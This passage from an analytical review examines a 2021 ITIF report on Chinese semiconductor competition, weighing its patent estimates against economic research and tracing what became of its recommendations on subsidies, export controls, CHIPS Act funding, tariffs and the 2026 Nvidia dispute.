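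"U.S. patents" is also ambiguous. It could mean patents the US patent office issues to anyone, or patents American companies hold. The total of 19,500 fits only the first meaning. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, counts 19,006 semiconductor patents issued in 2016, of which 5,739 went to inventors in the United States, in its table *USPTO patents granted in semiconductors, by region, country, or economy* (2018). If American inventors received the same share of the 740 extra patents, they would gain a little over 200.

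### Research on Chinese competition

Economists have studied whether competition from China reduces innovation, and the two best-known papers disagree. David Autor and colleagues, in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. They found that companies in industries facing more Chinese imports had lower sales and profits, spent less on research and obtained fewer patents. The effect was larger for companies that were already less profitable.

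This supports Ezell's mechanism, but it may not apply well to the leading chipmakers, which were very profitable. Electronics was also difficult to study because patenting in computing was rising quickly for reasons unrelated to China. The researchers found the negative effect only after allowing for such trends.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen reached the opposite conclusion for Europe in *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016). They studied companies in twelve countries between 1996 and 2007 and found that those facing more Chinese competition obtained more patents, used more information technology and became more productive. Workers also moved towards the more advanced companies. As a test, they used the end of import quotas on Chinese textiles, which happened for reasons that had little to do with innovation in Europe. Other economists have since questioned how robust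 the patent result is.

Neither paper is about subsidised competitors at the frontier of an industry. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011) is a closer match. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon modelled the market for computer processors and estimated that Intel's products would have improved 4.2 percent faster if AMD had not existed. Ezell would expect faster improvement, since a company with more of the market has more to gain from research. But they also estimated that higher prices would have left buyers $12 billion a year worse off. Ezell leaves out the effect of competition on prices. Subsidised chips are cheaper, and customers may use the savings to innovate in other industries.

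### The same argument against US export controls

If lost sales reduce research, it shouldn't matter which government causes the loss. In November 2025 Trelysa Long, an ITIF analyst, applied the mechanism to American policy in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*. She modelled what would happen if US companies could no longer sell chips to China at all, which goes far beyond the existing controls. They would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion. If they lost a tenth of their sales to China, research spending would fall by a little over $1 billion.

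Long calculates the lost research spending by multiplying the lost sales by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that US companies spent on research. She therefore assumes that research spending falls in proportion to sales, so her result can't be evidence that it does. She calls a constant share conservative because she expects the share to fall when revenue falls, but it rose in the 2001 slump.

The model also allows an estimate of the worldwide effect, which was the subject of the 2021 report. Long assumes that foreign companies would pick up all the sales the Americans lost, with South Korean companies gaining $21 billion and Chinese ones $9 billion. If these foreign companies spent their usual shares of sales on research, they would add nearly $8 billion. Worldwide research spending would then fall by about $6 billion, less than half the American loss.

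For CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher, then a visiting fellow there, studied the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares. He used their calls with investors to decide which ones US controls on sales to China had affected. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

After the US restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, research rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, research rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

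The controls almost certainly didn't cause this increase. Schumacher's first explanation is demand for AI. The controls covered the chips that AI data centres need, so the affected companies also gained the most from the boom. He adds that governments were subsidising the industry at the time, that companies kept their most innovative customers and suppliers, and that the leading companies were profitable enough to absorb a loss.

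The study can't show how much the affected companies would have spent without the controls. It doesn't examine their revenue, and it came too early to count patents filed after the 2022 controls. Its averages give a small company the same weight as Nvidia. Schumacher also chose the companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, which may have left out some that had done badly.

His results count against predictions that the 2022 controls would quickly reduce research. They are weaker evidence against Ezell's mechanism, because he would expect companies that earned more from AI to spend more on research, as these companies did.

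### Research spending and Moore's Law since 2019

American chip companies have roughly doubled their research spending since the year of Ezell's patent estimate. ITIF puts the 2024 total at $56.2 billion, but it seems to have calculated this as 17.7 percent of sales, a rate from a European survey of large companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association's own total is $70.0 billion. The newest figure is a record $76.8 billion for 2025, reported by the association's research director in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca 2026).

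| | US chip companies' sales | Their research spending | Research as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $194 billion | about $40 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $318 billion | $70.0 billion | 22% |
| 2025 | $425 billion | $76.8 billion | 18% |

Official figures are similar. According to NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, chip manufacturers spent $47.4 billion on research within the United States in 2021. After adjusting for inflation, research spending has risen by about half since 2019.

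In 2025 sales grew by a third and research by only a tenth, so research doesn't follow sales from year to year. Over the six years the two grew at more similar rates, which fits the view that research follows sales slowly.

Moore's Law has continued to slow. TSMC estimates that, for a typical chip, its 3 nm generation fits about 30 percent more transistors into the same area than 5 nm, and 2 nm fits at least 15 percent more than 3 nm. Density therefore rose about 50 percent from 2020 to 2025, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it more than fivefold.

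Chip designers have partly made up for this by joining several pieces of silicon together. Nvidia's A100 processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on one piece, and its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion on two. The number of transistors per processor has therefore doubled about every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's Law, but the number per piece has doubled only every 3.7 years.

Sales lost to China are an unlikely cause of this slowdown. In 2025 American companies had 53.4 percent of the world market, which LaRocca says was their highest share since 1984, and they spent more on research than ever before. The causes are more likely physical. Some parts of a chip, such as the memory cells built into processors, have almost stopped shrinking, and each further step takes more research than the last.

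## The recommendations, what became of them and how the report was received

Ezell makes seven recommendations. Five ask the United States to work with "like-minded nations" against Chinese practices, and two ask Congress to spend more on the American chip industry. The spending proposals don't depend on his case against China, since more public research could help chips improve faster regardless of what was slowing them down.

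### Subsidy rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines a subsidy as a financial contribution from a government or "public body" that benefits the recipient. Ezell wants "public body" to cover state-owned companies and private firms under state influence. He would also reverse the burden of proof, so that a country that subsidised an industry would have to show that it had harmed nobody else. The WTO would presume harm if the country hadn't reported the subsidy on time.

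This would help complaining countries, which usually have to prove harm from subsidies whose terms they can't see. But WTO members don't seem to have adopted any of it, and new rules need consensus, so China could block them. The United States might not have liked the result either, since it would have had to prove that its own chip subsidies, which Ezell also recommends, harmed no foreign chipmaker. He also wants WTO members to discuss subsidies every year with the organisation's Appellate Body, which had no members when his report came out because the US government had blocked new appointments.

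### Takeovers, espionage and joint research

A 2018 law lets the US government review even minority investments in companies with sensitive technology. Ezell wants US allies to align their reviews with this law and share information, because a buyer that one country rejects can try another. By his figures, 65 percent of the $56.8 billion that Chinese businesses had invested in foreign technology since 2014 went to countries other than the United States.

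Allied governments have since stopped or reversed several chip deals. In November 2022 Germany blocked the sale of an Elmos chip factory to a Chinese-owned company, and Britain ordered the Chinese-owned Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a factory in Newport. Ezell also suggested adding six countries, including Germany and Japan, to the list of states whose investors get lighter review in the United States. New Zealand joined the list in 2022, but none of the six seems to have joined.

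On espionage, he proposes a larger version of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Members would list the companies and people who had stolen or tried to steal technology, and keep them out of their markets. No such alliance seems to exist, though the heads of the Five Eyes security services appeared together in California in October 2023 to warn companies about Chinese theft. One risk is that a company could be listed and later acquitted. The US government put Fujian Jinhua on a trade blacklist in October 2018, more than five years before a judge acquitted it of stealing Micron's secrets.

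The joint research would include "semiconductor moonshots", such as a desktop machine that could make small batches of chips without a billion-dollar fab. Ezell hoped that a proposed $750 million international fund for secure chips would be a first step. Congress provided $500 million in 2022, for telecoms as well as chips. The State Department has used it mainly to strengthen supply chains in partner countries.

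### Money for factories and research

Ezell's sixth recommendation is that Congress fully fund the CHIPS for America Act. He says its factory grants would help match what other governments offer. Bown and Wang (2024) explain in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* that policymakers hope such subsidies will give their local industry a lasting advantage from moving first, and perhaps create a cluster of companies like Silicon Valley.

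Ezell lists the Act's contents as they stood in the bill senators introduced in 2020, which he dates to 2019. The version Congress passed at the end of 2020 left out the tax credit, which he still asked the new Congress to fund. President Biden signed a much larger package, the CHIPS and Science Act, on 9 August 2022.

| | In Ezell's 2021 report | In the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Factory grants | $10 billion, to match state and local incentives | $39 billion |
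| Research | $7 billion over five years | $11 billion |
| Tax credit for factories and equipment | 40% | 25% (Congress raised it to 35% in 2025) |
| International fund | $750 million | $500 million |

Ezell's report probably had little to do with this. The programme was already in law when he wrote, both parties supported it, and chip companies lobbied hard for the money during the worldwide chip shortage that followed.

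The factory grants seem to have worked fairly well. Asad Ramzanali, a former official in the White House science office, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the United States had made none of the world's most advanced logic chips before the Act, and was on track to have 28 percent of the capacity for them by 2032 (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Companies had announced more than $500 billion of private investment, though some of that would presumably have come anyway, given the demand for AI chips.

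The Trump administration has since changed how the programme works. Ramzanali cites reports that job cuts in 2025 removed two-fifths of the staff of the office that runs the grants. In August 2025 the government announced that it would take a 10% stake in Intel in return for about $11 billion in subsidies. Ramzanali objects that the government had no legal authority to take the stake and that it released Intel from obligations attached to the grant. Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped write the Act, said Congress never meant the government to own a large part of a chip company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*).

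Ezell had criticised China for buying shares in chip companies on terms no private investor would accept. The Intel deal differs because the US government got shares for money it had planned to give away, which makes the subsidy smaller. But the deal also gives Washington a financial interest in one competitor.

The research programme has changed more. Its centrepiece was a national centre where companies could share facilities and work on problems too risky or distant for any one of them. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cut off Natcast, the nonprofit running the centre, and stopped funding three flagship research facilities. It now funds individual companies, in what it calls a venture-capital approach. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million, and Nazzaro reports that it will take a minority stake in each. It has also completed awards of up to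 $389 million to four companies working on power chips and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026), and up to $38 million to Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

Ramzanali fears that the new approach will pay for research companies would have done anyway. This is a serious objection by Ezell's own reasoning, because public money makes up for lost private research only if it pays for extra research. Companies that are short of cash might well do more research with a grant, but large, profitable ones may spend less of their own money.

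Last, Ezell recommends that the federal government at least triple its spending on chip research. In 2019 it spent $1.7 billion on this research and another $4.3 billion in related fields, while American companies spent about $40 billion. Forty years earlier, federal spending had been more than double the industry's.

Tripling the total would mean spending at least $5.1 billion a year. The $7 billion over five years that Ezell wanted for the CHIPS Act, or $1.4 billion a year, would have raised it to only $3.1 billion. The $11 billion that Congress provided, also over five years, would have raised it to $3.9 billion, still short of his target, if agencies had spent it on schedule and kept up their other research. Much of that money was still unspent when the administration changed its policy.

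### Export controls

Ezell advised the United States to "eschew the application of unilateral export controls". If only American companies stop selling a product, Chinese buyers can often get it from Japan, South Korea or Europe. China then loses little, and the American companies lose revenue that could have paid for research, which is the same harm he attributes to Chinese subsidies. In 2025, ITIF applied this reasoning to US policy when it modeled a complete break with the Chinese market.

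Ezell wanted Washington to agree on export controls with Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has about 40 members, including Russia, and makes decisions by consensus. He proposed a smaller group outside it, whose members would choose the technologies to control and license them in the same way.

Ezell is less clear about the purpose of export controls. He criticises recent American controls for pursuing economic aims, and quotes a US law under which controls should focus on serious threats to national security. But he also wants the allies to agree on the threat that companies from "non-market economies" pose to the chip industry, which is an economic aim. Allies might accept controls on chips for weapons but refuse to give up sales to protect American companies' market share.

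The Biden administration imposed export controls before persuading allies to join. On 7 October 2022 it began to require licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. Its main stated reasons were military uses and AI. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important foreign equipment makers, agreed to join in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September, so for most of a year Japanese and Dutch companies could sell some machines that their American competitors could not.

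Ezell had warned about this problem, but it lasted less than a year for these two countries. They might have taken much longer to agree, or refused, if the United States hadn't acted first. The January agreement did not include four of the six partners he named.

Experts still disagree about whether controls hold China back. In his 2026 testimony, *Computing Power and Competition*, Charles Wessner of CSIS warned that they can push Chinese companies to develop substitutes, and said those companies had made substantial progress in chipmaking equipment and materials. He would keep the controls but spend more on American research and production. In his 2024 report for ITIF, Ezell thought controls would make it very difficult for China to build a complete chip industry alone.

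### Tariffs

Ezell's seven recommendations did not include tariffs, but tariffs became one of the US government's main responses to Chinese chips. On 23 December 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the United States act against unfair foreign practices without going through the WTO.

A year later USTR published its decision in its *Notice of Action* (2025). It found that China had issued more than 100 plans for the chip industry over 25 years. The last market-share goals China had published were 80 percent of sales at home and 56 percent abroad. USTR concluded that China's pursuit of dominance was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It set a new tariff at zero until 23 June 2027, when the tariff will rise to a rate not yet announced. Chinese chips already faced a 50 percent tariff from an earlier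 case.

Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* reports that the US put off the new tariffs during a trade truce between Trump and Xi, which may explain the delay. USTR accepted much of Ezell's account of Chinese policy, including the subsidies, forced technology transfer and theft. But in its notice, USTR emphasises lost sales, low investment and dependence on Chinese supplies, and does not argue that China has slowed innovation.

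In January 2026 President Trump imposed a separate 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips that companies import into the United States and then export to China. In a statement for ITIF, Ezell agreed that the United States makes too few chips but said tariffs were the wrong remedy. He welcomed the new tariff's narrow scope and said wider tariffs would raise costs for American industry. As in 2021, he preferred investment in research, factories and skills. By his 2021 reasoning, though, even the narrow tariff could reduce American companies' research, because it applies to their sales to China.

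### The dispute over Nvidia's sales to China

In November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, led to new demands for tighter controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. US authorities also suspected Megaspeed, which had reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, of helping Chinese customers evade the controls. The company denies wrongdoing.

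ITIF argued against broad new restrictions. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), Daniel Castro wrote that the United States should use targeted enforcement to stop China's military from getting advanced chips. He criticised three bills in Congress. One would extend controls to chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet, another would let Congress block individual sales, and the third would require security mechanisms to help verify where chips are. He feared that they would weaken American companies and leave the market to Chinese ones.

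Castro also points out that Beijing already steers buyers towards Chinese chips. In November 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use them, and two months later discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip. This partly undercuts his case, because Nvidia loses fewer sales to American controls if Beijing would have blocked some of those sales anyway. He replies in effect that Chinese AI companies still want Nvidia's best chips, so Nvidia still has sales to lose.

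Supporters of tighter controls worry more about what China does with the chips. In *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, Tian (2026) points to a growing public record of security problems. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Some supporters also believe that AI may soon build its own successors, which could turn a short American lead into a decisive one. Ezell's mechanism doesn't address these arguments, because it covers only how controls reduce research.

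Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much the choice matters. The table gives its projections of how many times more AI computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

| US policy | If China's chip output grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips through US cloud firms | 5 times | 3 times |
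| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in either column. But opponents such as Huang argue that controls would speed up China's chip industry. If the controls moved China from slow to fast growth, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies. The controls would still matter before then, since Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the 2027 lead from sixfold to twelvefold.

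A Commerce Department rule in November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, and later that month the department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. In early December Congress was still considering further limits, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

### Press coverage and replies

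The figure of 5,100 missing patents got the most attention when the report came out. ITIF put it in its press release, *China’s Semiconductor Market Grab Undermines Global Innovation* (2021), and Borak's South China Morning Post article featured it at the top. The article also described the proposals for factory grants and research and included Beijing's denial of theft, but it did not examine how Ezell had reached the number. His stated assumptions give only about 740.

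The Washington International Trade Association, a forum for people who work on trade policy, reposted the report's introduction, including the claim of more than 5,000 lost patents. It added no comment.

The report seems to have drawn little wider response. Neither USTR's notice nor the testimony by Ramzanali and Wessner cites it, and no detailed criticism of its figures, Chinese or otherwise, seems to have attracted attention. ITIF itself has reused the report's argument that lost sales mean lost research to oppose some American controls. Ezell's 2024 report, however, complicates his earlier claim that Chinese firms patent much less than others. It found that 55 percent of the world's semiconductor patent applications in 2021–22 came from China, though application counts are a poor measure of the inventions' quality.

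Chinese trade bodies answered similar charges at a March 2025 hearing, according to USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025). Cao Wenjia, of a chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics exporters, said US companies' share of world chip sales had risen from 46 percent in 2018 to 50.2 percent in 2023. She saw no sign of injury in those figures, and noted that the US government was itself spending $52.7 billion under the CHIPS Act. Xu Ximing, of the Chinese carmakers' association, said China had imported more than 90 percent of the chips for its car industry in 2023, and that the shortage after 2020 had pushed local companies to expand.

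A rising American share makes it harder to argue that Chinese subsidies had already taken a large part of American companies' research money. It doesn't prove that the subsidies did no harm, since the share might have risen further without them. Cao also warned that US export controls were driving Chinese companies away from American chips, and ITIF made a similar argument the following year.
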